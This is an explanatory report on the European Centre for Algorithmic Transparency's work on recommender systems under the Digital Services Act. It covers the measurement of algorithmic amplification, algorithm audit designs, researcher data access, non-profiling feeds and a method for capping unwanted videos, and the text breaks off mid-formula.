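# Research by the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on recommender systems and algorithmic amplification

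## What ECAT does, and what it means for a feed to amplify content

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a European Commission unit that inspects and studies the algorithms of large online platforms and search engines. It helps enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Its research focuses on recommender systems, the software that picks and orders what people see in a feed.

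ECAT launched in April 2023 (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2026). Digital Watch reported its official opening in Spain in *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) Inaugurated in Seville*. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with DG CONNECT, the Commission department that enforces the DSA. In a JRC leaflet, Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) say ECAT supplies scientific and technical expertise to the Commission, which alone supervises how the largest services meet their duties on risks to society.

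"Largest" has a legal meaning here. A very large platform is a platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has formally designated. *Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act* (Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2024) gives a list of 25, which includes TikTok, X and YouTube but also Wikipedia, Booking.com, Zalando and several pornography sites.

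### Inspections, research and networking

ECAT has three main activities. The first is inspection, which includes technical tests of platforms' algorithms to support DSA enforcement and advice on how regulators and researchers can access platforms' data. The second is research into how algorithmic systems affect society, including ways to measure risks and to build fairer and more transparent recommender systems. The third is networking with outside researchers. For example, the call for *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026) invited papers on how generative AI changes the risks of online platforms, for a meeting of about 90 people in Seville on 25 November.

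The public gets to see far less of the inspections than of the research. Article 69 of the DSA's final text (Council of the European Union, 2022) allows Commission officials and appointed experts to enter a very large platform's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms. Article 72 also allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms. But Article 84 binds officials and experts to professional secrecy, and Article 79 restricts the use of what they collect to the purposes of the DSA. The Commission must publish its decisions, including findings of non-compliance and fines, but Article 80 requires only the names of the parties and the main content, with due regard for confidential information. The technical work behind a decision can therefore remain unpublished.

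The research appears in journals, conference proceedings and JRC reports, and carries no official weight. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), who surveyed methods for auditing algorithms while working at the JRC, state in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* that the views are their own and not an official position of the Commission. Such papers don't indicate what inspectors found at a particular company, and inspectors may have found problems at a company that no paper discusses.

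The JRC is much larger than ECAT, and ECAT's news page also includes items about JRC work that ECAT did not do, such as a report on how the media in different countries cover school phone bans.

### How a platform builds a feed

A large platform has too many posts to score every one for each user, so it selects them in stages. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe the usual stages in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. First, a set of simple rules or a model that needs little computation gathers a limited pool of posts from accounts the user follows and, on most platforms, some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters remove posts that break the platform's rules or come from people the user has blocked. A model that needs more computation then scores each remaining post, and the platform sorts the posts by score. Hand-written rules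 may adjust the result, for example by limiting how many posts in a row can come from one author.

The score is usually a prediction of how the user will respond. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) explains that in 2020, Twitter (now X) used models to estimate the chance that a user would like, retweet or reply to a post. The inputs included the topic of the post, the user's past activity and any history between the user and the author. Video platforms can also use viewing behaviour, which provides data even on users who never like or comment. In a 2025 report on amplification, EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, lists watch duration, replays and pauses among the signals behind TikTok's main feed.

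These responses then change later scores. For example, an invented app ranks videos only by predicted watch time. It predicts 40 seconds for a cooking clip, 25 for a news clip and 10 for a friend's holiday video, and shows them in that order. The user watches the cooking clip to the end and swipes past the friend's video. Both reactions go into the training data, so the next cooking clip gets a higher prediction and the friend's next video a lower one. If the user also follows the cook, the cook's posts enter the candidate pool every day from then on. The app gets no reaction to the clips it left out, so it has little chance to correct any wrong predictions about them.

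This loop is why Lum and Lazovich object to the phrase "the algorithm". People generally mean the model that scores the main feed, but Lum and Lazovich consider the whole system to be the algorithm. Search results, suggestions of accounts to follow and moderation models also affect what a user sees, which affects whom the user follows and therefore what the main feed can draw on.

### What the DSA asks of recommender systems

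The DSA's definition is broad too. Under Article 3, a recommender system is a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise specific information for users, including in response to a search, or for "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". The wording does not require machine learning or personal data, so read literally it covers a feed that puts the newest post first. Article 38 fits this reading because it requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, and that version is still a recommender system.

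Article 34 requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks are:

- the spread of illegal content
- actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private and family life, personal data, freedom of expression and information (including media freedom and pluralism), non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
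- actual or foreseeable harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- actual or foreseeable harm relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

Platforms must examine five factors that may influence these risks. The first is the design of their recommender systems, and the others are content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices.

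Article 35 requires platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified in their assessments, with attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. The listed options include testing and adapting recommender systems, and changing a platform's interface, moderation, advertising or protections for children. If a platform intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

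### Amplified compared with what?

Article 34 also requires platforms to analyse the "amplification" of illegal content and of material that breaks their own terms. Article 3 defines some two dozen terms but not amplification. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) warned about this gap in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court*, when the DSA was still a draft. They found that people used the word to mean three things: reach beyond what content would have had under a different design, a platform showing content at all, and a platform showing content that users did not ask for or could not see the reason for.

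Of the three usages, the first is the most useful, and it is the one that researchers can measure. It defines algorithmic amplification as the extra reach that a ranking system gives to content, compared with a stated baseline. A claim of amplification is meaningless without that baseline, because even if a million people saw a video, whether the ranking system amplified it depends on how many would have seen it otherwise. The second usage is too broad to be of much help, since every feed would count as amplifying everything it shows, and the third is about user control.

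People who agree on this can still have different baselines in mind. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, described two senses of "amplification" to EU DisinfoLab. In the first, a post gets high visibility because the system works as its makers intended, for example because the post is angry and the system favours posts that draw replies. In the second, a post gets more visibility than the system would normally give it, perhaps because a chief executive has ordered a boost for his own account. An angry post could therefore count as amplified when compared with a chronological feed, but not when compared with the platform's usual ranking. AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research thinks the second sense matters more.

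### Twitter's experiment on politicians' posts

The best-known measurement comes from inside Twitter and uses old data, from April to August 2020. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Huszár and colleagues compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. They counted a person as reached once half of a post had been on that person's screen for half a second.

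Their amplification ratio divides reach in one group by reach in the other, after adjusting for the size of the groups:

$$\text{amplification ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the ranked-feed group that saw the content}}{\text{share of the chronological-feed group that saw it}}$$

Suppose 6% of users with the ranked feed see at least one post by a certain politician, against 4% of users with the chronological feed. The ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, which Huszár and colleagues would report as 50% because they set equal reach at 0%. Comparing percentages adjusts for group size. The ranked group in their study was four times as large as the chronological group, so raw counts would have made almost everything look amplified.

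The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. Every major party reached more people through the ranked feed, in some cases over three times as many. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief about ranked feeds.

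When the researchers computed a ratio for each politician separately, party membership made no significant difference. This seems to contradict the party-level result, but both can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 4% of chronological users and 6% of ranked users, a ratio of 1.5. Among chronological users, each party's two politicians reach the same people, so each party reaches 4%. Among ranked users, the first party's politicians both reach the same 6%, so the party's ratio is also 1.5. The second party's politicians reach two separate groups of 6%, so the party reaches 12% and has a ratio of 3. Even with the baseline fixed, researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure amplification for individual politicians or for parties.

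The researchers themselves note other limits. Users with the chronological feed saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and then shared, so the two groups were never fully separate. The researchers expect this to have reduced the measured differences. Twitter also kept changing its ranking during the experiment. The researchers do not explain why the right gained more, though parties may use the platform differently.

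### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

The ratio changes with the baseline, even if the feed stays the same. In the invented example, 6% of users with the ranked feed saw the politician, compared with 4% with the chronological feed, so the ratio was 1.5. If the platform's previous ranking system would have reached 5%, the ratio against that system is 1.2. If a plain list of the most popular posts would have reached 8%, the ratio is 0.75, and the same feed appears to suppress the politician.

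Stray and colleagues argue that a chronological feed also involves choices, so it is not the true baseline. Sorting by time favours accounts that post often, offers no defence against spam and can let through more borderline content than a ranked feed does. Facebook would have to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts a friend has commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a later comparison of Twitter's two feeds, found that news outlets were far more dominant in the chronological one. A ranked feed could therefore seem to demote journalism when part of the gap comes from how often news outlets post.

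That study also measured the amplification of individual accounts by subtracting the number of an author's posts in the chronological feeds from the number in the ranked feeds. Elon Musk's score was far higher than anyone else's. Subtraction favors accounts that already appear often, while a ratio can give a very small account a high score. For example, an account that goes from 1,000 appearances in the chronological feeds to 1,500 in the ranked feeds scores 500 by subtraction and 1.5 by ratio. An account that goes from 2 to 6 scores 4 by subtraction and 3 by ratio.

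Lum and Lazovich argue that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and the platform helped to shape that list. If the platform favoured certain accounts for years, they gained extra followers, who now count as part of the baseline. Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with identical interests and gave a few of them an unearned boost in the ranking. In each round, users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers measured amplification as a ratio against a chronological feed. When the boost had been the same throughout, they found no amplification, however large the boost. When there had been no earlier boost, a large current one produced a ratio of about four. When the earlier boost had been large and the current one was small, the ratio fell below one, so accounts that still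 had an advantage appeared to be at a disadvantage.

The simulation's makers admit that it is crude, because real people do not follow accounts at random. But the mechanism probably applies to Twitter's experiment, because users with the chronological feed still received suggestions of whom to follow, personalised search results and notifications. Any advantage these gave to some politicians is already included in the ratio's denominator, so the ratio does not measure it.

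Lum and Lazovich advise starting from the concern that prompted the measurement. For plainly harmful content, they would count how many people see it and drop the baseline. That suits the first risk in Article 34, since illegal content does damage even if a chronological feed would also have spread it. For unfair differences between groups, they would compare exposure directly and also check whether readers are satisfied with what they get. This approach is harder to apply to civic discourse, because parties differ in how many people want to hear from them, and the platform has already influenced the usual evidence of that demand, the list of followers.

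## How ECAT researchers classify and design algorithm audits

Huszár and colleagues could measure amplification because Twitter had kept some users on the old feed. Outsiders rarely have such a comparison group, so they have to infer what a ranking system does from what it shows them. This kind of investigation is an algorithm audit, a structured attempt to find out what an algorithm in a live service does and what risks it creates. In June 2025, Panigutti and colleagues reviewed such audits, sorted them into four designs and matched each design to duties in the DSA.

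The reviewers gathered 300 studies by searching Google Scholar and Scopus and following up references. They chose 40 to read in full, each of which either presented a method for investigating algorithmic risks in digital services or gave an example of such an investigation. They then added more papers from the reference lists of those 40. This is a narrative review, so it relies more on the reviewers' judgement than a systematic review does, and they acknowledge that it is less comprehensive. It is useful as a guide to methods, but not for estimating how common a harm is. Published audits also concentrate on Western democracies and content in English, according to a 2024 review by Urman and colleagues cited in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025).

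Panigutti and colleagues sort audits by purpose and treat data collection as a separate choice, because a researcher with automated accounts and an auditor with access to the platform's code may be asking the same question. Earlier reviews mostly sorted audits by how the auditors collected their data, which made sense when outsiders had few ways to get any. Under the DSA, researchers can now request a platform's internal data, and the auditors whom platforms must hire every year can test systems from the inside.

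### The four designs

A risk-uncovering study starts when someone happens to notice a problem while using a service, forms a theory about the cause, tests it and tells other people. For example, users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by submitting different scores, then changed how they wrote reviews to draw attention to the problem. Journalists and campaign groups do this more systematically, so the evidence ranges from anecdotes to large investigations. The main use of these studies under the DSA is to identify risks that a platform's assessment under Article 34 has missed, or that its countermeasures under Article 35 don't address.

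Researchers use reverse engineering to work out how a system turns inputs into outputs without access to its code. They pick a feature, form a hypothesis about what drives it, vary one input while holding the others steady, and test whether the outputs changed more than chance would explain. In the black-box version, they know only the inputs and outputs. Boeker and Urman used pairs of matching automated accounts on TikTok to compare the effects of language, location and different reactions to videos, and found that following an account changed the recommendations most.

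In a grey-box audit, researchers know something about the system's internal steps. Andreou and colleagues reasoned that Facebook's advertising system infers facts about users, selects an audience and then matches ads to people. They ran their own ad campaigns and compared the targeting with the explanations Facebook gave users who asked why they were seeing an ad.

Both versions of reverse engineering use controlled experiments, and the resulting measurements can show whether a platform's description of its system is true. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 26 has a similar rule for ads. Researchers can also use reverse engineering to check whether the alternative feed required by Article 38 works without profiling.

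An interface design study examines what an interface encourages people to do. Experts choose one part of a service, list the actions its design makes easy, and judge whether those actions could lead to harm, sometimes with the help of interviews or laboratory sessions. Munn and colleagues examined YouTube's comment section, where users could comment anonymously, downvotes did not reduce the number of upvotes, the comments with the most engagement went to the top, and nothing rewarded people for a record of good comments. They concluded that this design favours provocative comments, which attract reactions, rise to the top and then attract more. Such qualitative evidence identifies a plausible route from design to harm, which platforms need for their risk assessments under Article 34 and countermeasures under Article 35, but it does not measure the size of the harm.

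Risk-measuring studies measure the size of a risk. The researchers choose a risk, state a hypothesis, design the comparison, collect data, label it if necessary and analyse it statistically. Hussein and colleagues, for example, had automated accounts watch YouTube videos that promoted or opposed conspiracy theories. They varied the accounts' watch history, age and gender, kept the browser and cookies the same, and had people label the videos that YouTube then recommended. Other studies are observational. Jiang and colleagues collected existing YouTube comments and compared moderation on left-leaning and right-leaning videos, allowing for differences in engagement and hate speech. Results like these can be used to check whether a platform has assessed a risk properly under Article 34, and whether its countermeasures under Article 35 reduce it.

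### From a complaint to a measurement

Findings from one audit design can inform another. Suppose several parents report that their children's feeds on a video app have filled with sad videos. Researchers reverse-engineer the feed and find that viewing time affects it more than likes do. An interface study then shows that videos start on their own and repeat, so a user who merely hesitates adds viewing time. The researchers can now measure whether watching sad videos for longer raises the share of such videos that the app recommends.

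Panigutti and colleagues explain their checklist with a similar question about watch time and harmful videos. The study below is invented and based on that question.

The researchers create 90 test accounts (often called sock puppets in the literature), which imitate users so that an auditor can record what the system shows. They divide the accounts into groups of three that share the same phone model, location, language and stated age, and run at the same hours. On the first day, every account plays 200 videos for five seconds each so the researchers can check that the feeds start out alike. For the next six days, one account in each group plays sad videos for 30 seconds and all others for five. The other two accounts play the same number of videos for 30 seconds, but these are picked at random.

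The treatment is the extra viewing time on sad videos. The outcome is the share of sad videos among the 200 that the app shows each account on the eighth day. The two accounts that choose at random are the baseline. They need the same number of long views as the treated account, because otherwise the treated account would be more active, and the app might respond to that activity alone.

Confounders are other factors that could vary with the treatment and affect the outcome. With real users, the obvious confounder is interest. Someone who lingers on sad videos may also search for them and follow people who post them, and any of these habits could change the feed. The test accounts avoid this problem because they never search, like or follow. Matching them on age, language and location removes several other confounders.

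Two accounts that follow the same rule still get different videos, so each group has two baseline accounts. The difference between those two shows how much feeds vary without any treatment.

Finally, people label all 18,000 videos from the eighth day as sad or not sad, without knowing which account received them. If the treated accounts average 18% sad videos and the baseline accounts 6%, the gap of 12 percentage points is much larger than a typical difference of two points between the two baseline accounts in a group. Suppose also that the treated account has a higher share of sad videos than the first baseline account in 28 of the 30 groups. If viewing time made no difference, each group would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 28 or more heads in 30 tosses is less than one in a million.

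Dividing 18 by 6 gives 3, a ratio with the same form as the amplification ratio in Twitter's experiment but a different baseline. It doesn't show that the app promotes sad videos more than other kinds. Cooking videos might also triple if an account lingered on them, so a careful team would add a set of accounts that does that. If both kinds of video triple, the app supplies more of whatever people watch, and the question becomes how that affects someone who is already unhappy.

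Test accounts can't answer that question because they have no mood that could worsen. They also can't show how many real people linger on sad videos, or whether those people get bored, look for something funnier or close the app. A script that lingers on every sad video for six days is more consistent than a person would be, so the tripling might overstate what happens to most users. Harpenau and colleagues note that scripts probably imitate people least well when a study depends on more than the first few interactions.

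### Ways of collecting the data

An audit of the same question would look different with other data. Panigutti and colleagues compare six methods that researchers can use without access to a platform's internal systems, and Harpenau and colleagues add practical detail on most of them.

| Route | What it offers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: software copies what a site displays | Public content as the site shows it, in large amounts | Changes to the site break the code; platforms often forbid or block it; it usually misses how the system responds to users |
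| API: a channel through which a platform supplies data to other programs | Convenient data for less work | The platform decides what to include, and researchers must trust or check that it matches what users see |
| Crowdsourcing and data donation: users share their own records | What real people saw | Volunteers may be untypical; privacy needs strong protection; causes are hard to isolate |
| Surveys and interviews | Users' experiences and opinions | Poor memory and the wish to look good distort answers; users can't see how the algorithm works |
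| Test accounts | Controlled comparisons of one factor at a time | Imitation is imperfect; platforms may block the accounts; registering phone numbers can cost a lot |
| Carrier puppets: accounts that also publish material, such as ads | How a system distributes that material | Real users see the material, so the audit can affect them |

Most of the papers in the review combine several routes. In the sad-video study, test accounts could establish that viewing time changes the feed, and donated data could show how often real feeds end up that way. An experiment on randomly chosen real users would be ideal, but outsiders can't run one on their own, though platforms routinely do to test new features. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that meaningful audits are possible with little access, but that a platform's support can make the results considerably more precise and better at establishing causes.

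The DSA has created some new data sources. Platforms must send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public Transparency Database, and very large platforms must publish a searchable record of their ads. Neither source reveals much about how a feed ranks ordinary posts, so researchers need data access under Article 40 to study that.

### Asking a platform for its data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. For data that is already public, they apply directly to the platform. According to guidance from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and access only what they need to study systemic risks. For non-public data, they must become vetted researchers, which requires a national regulator to approve them and their project. *Vetted Researcher Data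 Access*, a guidance page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, describe most of the procedure for non-public data:

1. The researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, either in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. They describe the project, the risk and the data they want.
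2. A coordinator in the researchers' own country passes the application on to the coordinator in the platform's country, which alone can decide.
3. If that coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies how the platform should give access.
4. The platform either agrees or asks the coordinator to amend the request, and mediation may follow.
5. The researchers get access. The coordinator continues to oversee them and can end the access if they no longer meet the conditions, as the law firm Matheson points out.

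The "standoff" in the title refers to researchers having to specify data they cannot see. For instance, they have to guess what platforms record about viewing time.

ECAT's public role in data access is to provide guidance. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access in July 2025, and ECAT published answers to researchers' questions about them. In September, staff from the JRC and DG CONNECT, with a colleague from Sapienza University of Rome, gave a three-hour tutorial in Prague at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. *Data Access for Recommender Systems Research* (Vinagre, Porcaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme. The first hour covered the law and how to connect a research question to a systemic risk, and the second covered the two kinds of data. In the third, participants drafted a mock application for non-public data.

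Real applications have gone badly so far. The portal for them opened on 28 October 2025, and Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* how their team applied that day for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, including reported content and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that the team had failed five of seven conditions. For example, it found that they had not adequately justified the data and time periods they requested or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also failed to prove that they were researchers because they had sent documents in the wrong language. Two of the team had taken part in an official pilot for Article 40, so inexperience is only part of the explanation. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving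 a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access. In a talk on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that coordinators had approved none of the applications, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also found that the catalogues in which platforms list their available data were superficial.

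Some platforms would rather have researchers propose hypotheses and let the platforms run the tests. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) heard this in meetings with company representatives and object to it in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. They cite research that Meta conducted with outside academics around the 2020 US election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms at the time, but the published research did not disclose this. Meta's platforms therefore appeared better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, and outsiders unaware of the change could not correct for it.

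Public data is easier to get, though much depends on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly because of how it treated researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists X's restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and blocking of scraping. Under the decision, platforms may not use their contracts to ban scraping by qualifying researchers, which weakens one of the main objections to scraping. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

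### The yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 requires every very large platform to undergo an independent audit each year and to give the auditors meaningful access to its algorithms, including testing environments. The auditors don't have to wait for a coordinator. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the group of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

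Compliance audits assess whether a platform has met its legal duties. Panigutti and colleagues think their designs can help with these audits. For example, an auditor could use reverse engineering to check a platform's account of its recommender system, or a risk-measuring study to check whether a countermeasure reduces exposure to harmful videos.

The first round of audits fell well short of this. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors of six companies examined the rules on recommender systems. The DSA doesn't define several important terms, so some platforms supplied their own definitions, which gave them some influence over whether they passed. These definitions differed. TikTok defined the "main parameters" of a recommender system as broad categories of signals, while Snap defined them as the primary factors determining its output. The audits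 of Google and X contained no definition. The DSA also requires that users be able to change their recommender settings easily. Pinterest interpreted this as a pop-up and a single click, while Snap required only that the tools be available to all users.

The auditors also used different methods. Google's auditor compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing a setting, a small reverse-engineering experiment. Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents and a sample change to one system. TikTok's auditor asked TikTok to evaluate its own settings against internal benchmarks, and X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable. Passes for YouTube and Facebook therefore rest on quite different evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers YouTube's audit the most robust on outcomes, and wants common definitions and minimum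 standards for data and evidence.

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the company again refused to introduce age verification across its site. They also caution that the risk assessments and audits do not address whether platforms are keeping users safe.

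The review by Panigutti and colleagues relied on published audits, so it largely omits platforms' investigations of their own algorithms. These internal investigations may well include the best evidence, since a company's own staff can run experiments on real users. Panigutti and colleagues hoped that the risk assessments the DSA requires platforms to publish would reveal more of this work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute judged that the early assessments and audits reported too little about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions.

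## User control: feeds without profiling and limits on unwanted content

Two of the rules those auditors had to check give users some control over their feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms in general to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria for suggesting something and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several options, the platform must let users switch between them at any time through a control that is easy to reach.

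Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests or behaviour. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, a version without profiling is roughly one without personalisation, and the requirement covers ads as well as posts.

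Two users can see different posts even when their feeds don't use profiling. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, but no software evaluates the user's interests to sort the posts. Dutch courts have treated such a feed as a non-profiling option.

### Presenting the choice and remembering it

The DSA contains little detail on how platforms should present these options. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this on 17 September 2026 in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. It says platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled one and honour the choice users make. It also says platforms should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile users while the non-profiling option is on. Otherwise, platforms could keep profiling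 people who had opted out and use those profiles as soon as they switched back.

Meta objected to the draft, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or bans collecting data for profiling while the non-profiling option is on. The EDPB kept both points. According to its consultation report (EDPB, 2026), it added that not all recommender systems pose risks and clarified that the ban concerns profiling for recommendations. Article 38 of the DSA is a single sentence that doesn't mention presentation, so a court could still side with Meta on that point.

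In September 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram put users back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that the Amsterdam District Court agreed with the group on 2 October. The court found that having to choose repeatedly tires users out and infringes their autonomy, and it ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' chosen feed and make the non-profiled option easier to find. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

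By then Meta had appealed, but in that appeal it no longer contested the finding that it had broken the DSA. It plans to contest that finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that by July 2026 the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the relevant part of Article 27.

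A non-profiling feed can be easy to find but not worth using. Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta's version lacked essential functions, but the appeal court set this aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. Szymielewicz writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that platforms' alternative feeds are usually either chronological or filled with trending posts, that few people choose them, and that many who do soon switch back. Platforms can cite this as evidence that users prefer the profiled feed, but the evidence is weak because the only alternative on offer may be a poor one. The Commission has little data on this, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research that would include how often users switch to a non-profiling feed.

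### Checking that a feed ignores the user's history

Panigutti and colleagues suggest reverse engineering for this check but don't describe a specific test. Paired accounts with different histories would be suitable.

Suppose two test accounts watch football videos for a week, and a third watches baking videos. The researchers match all three as in the sad-video study and have them follow the same accounts, because even a chronological feed without profiling would differ if they followed different ones. They then switch all three to the non-profiling option and record the first 50 videos each receives at the same moment. If the two football accounts have 44 videos in common, about six videos can differ even between accounts with similar histories. If a football account and the baking account also share about 44, their different histories had no visible effect. If they share only 20, and the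 same happens in many such groups, the feed still depends on what people watched.

The researchers should also compare the profiled feeds before switching. If the football and baking accounts get the same videos while profiling is still on, a week of viewing was too little to influence the system, and the main test can't show anything.

A variation could test whether profiling stops, as the board demands. With the non-profiling option on, one account watches baking videos and another watches videos at random. The researchers then turn profiling back on. If the first account now gets far more baking videos than the second, the platform kept learning from the account's behaviour while the option was on. If not, the platform might still have collected the data and used it elsewhere, for example to choose ads.

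Any test would need to be repeated regularly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies that had used automated accounts and found that their results reproduced poorly, perhaps because TikTok had changed its system or because the original methods were flawed. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) nonetheless used such accounts to study a related rule, examining profiling in the ads that TikTok shows to minors.

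No ECAT test of a live non-profiling feed is public. Its inspectors may have run one, but professional secrecy would cover the results.

The yearly audits don't fill the gap. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that auditors could confirm a non-profiling mode existed, but not whether it eliminated profiling or merely used less data. Even the before-and-after comparison on YouTube did not measure how much users' settings influenced the recommendations. The reports on Facebook and Instagram, both by the accounting firm EY, were nearly identical, though the two services differ.

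TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid, writing that it could not obtain enough evidence to tell whether the recommender systems had responded properly to users' settings throughout the period. TikTok got a negative conclusion where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed on the basis of claims with little supporting data. Solarova and colleagues worry that platforms are penalised when their auditors are candid. They recommend audits with simulated users, a method they work on themselves. They saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

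### A limit on unwanted videos

Even a perfect non-profiling feed wouldn't suit users who like personalised recommendations but are tired of certain videos, because they would have to give up all personalisation to avoid those videos. Platforms offer buttons such as "Not interested" for this purpose, but users often don't know about them, and the buttons may have little effect.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to let users cap the share of unwanted videos in their recommendations. The researchers come from the JRC, the University of Trento and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and De Toni was a visiting scientist at ECAT. The paper won the top award at the 2025 RecSys conference, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025). The method uses each person's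 flags and viewing history, so it is for people who keep a profiled feed, and a platform could not offer it as the option without profiling that Article 38 requires.

They began with a month of data from April and May 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 300 million daily users. They kept the 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video by tapping either "Do not recommend" or "Report". Even in this group, about 60% of users flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw. The median user watched 4,623 videos that month, so at that rate a typical viewer would flag fewer than five. Both options take several taps, and many people probably swipe past what they dislike instead.

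Flagging a video did not reliably keep it out of a user's feed either. Kuaishou showed about 8% of these users a video they had already flagged. Watch time was also a poor indicator of unwanted content, because people watched flagged videos for about as much of their length as other videos. Maximising viewing would therefore do little to keep flagged videos out of feeds.

### Choosing the threshold

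De Toni and colleagues define the risk of a list of recommendations as the share of its videos that the user flags. One flagged video in a list of 20 gives a risk of 0.05.

To reduce that risk, they add a filter to an existing recommender system. Each video has a score for the user, such as its predicted relevance or the predicted chance that the user won't flag it. The filter drops every video that scores below a threshold, λ, and the system builds the list from what remains. A higher λ should let fewer unwanted videos through, but it also removes more good ones, so they look for the lowest λ that is safe enough.

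They find it with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses held-out data to set a threshold keeping an expected error rate below a chosen limit. The held-out data here consists of *n* lists with a record of what users flagged. For each possible λ, the researchers calculate the average risk of these lists after filtering, written R̂(λ). If the chosen limit is α, they take the lowest λ for which

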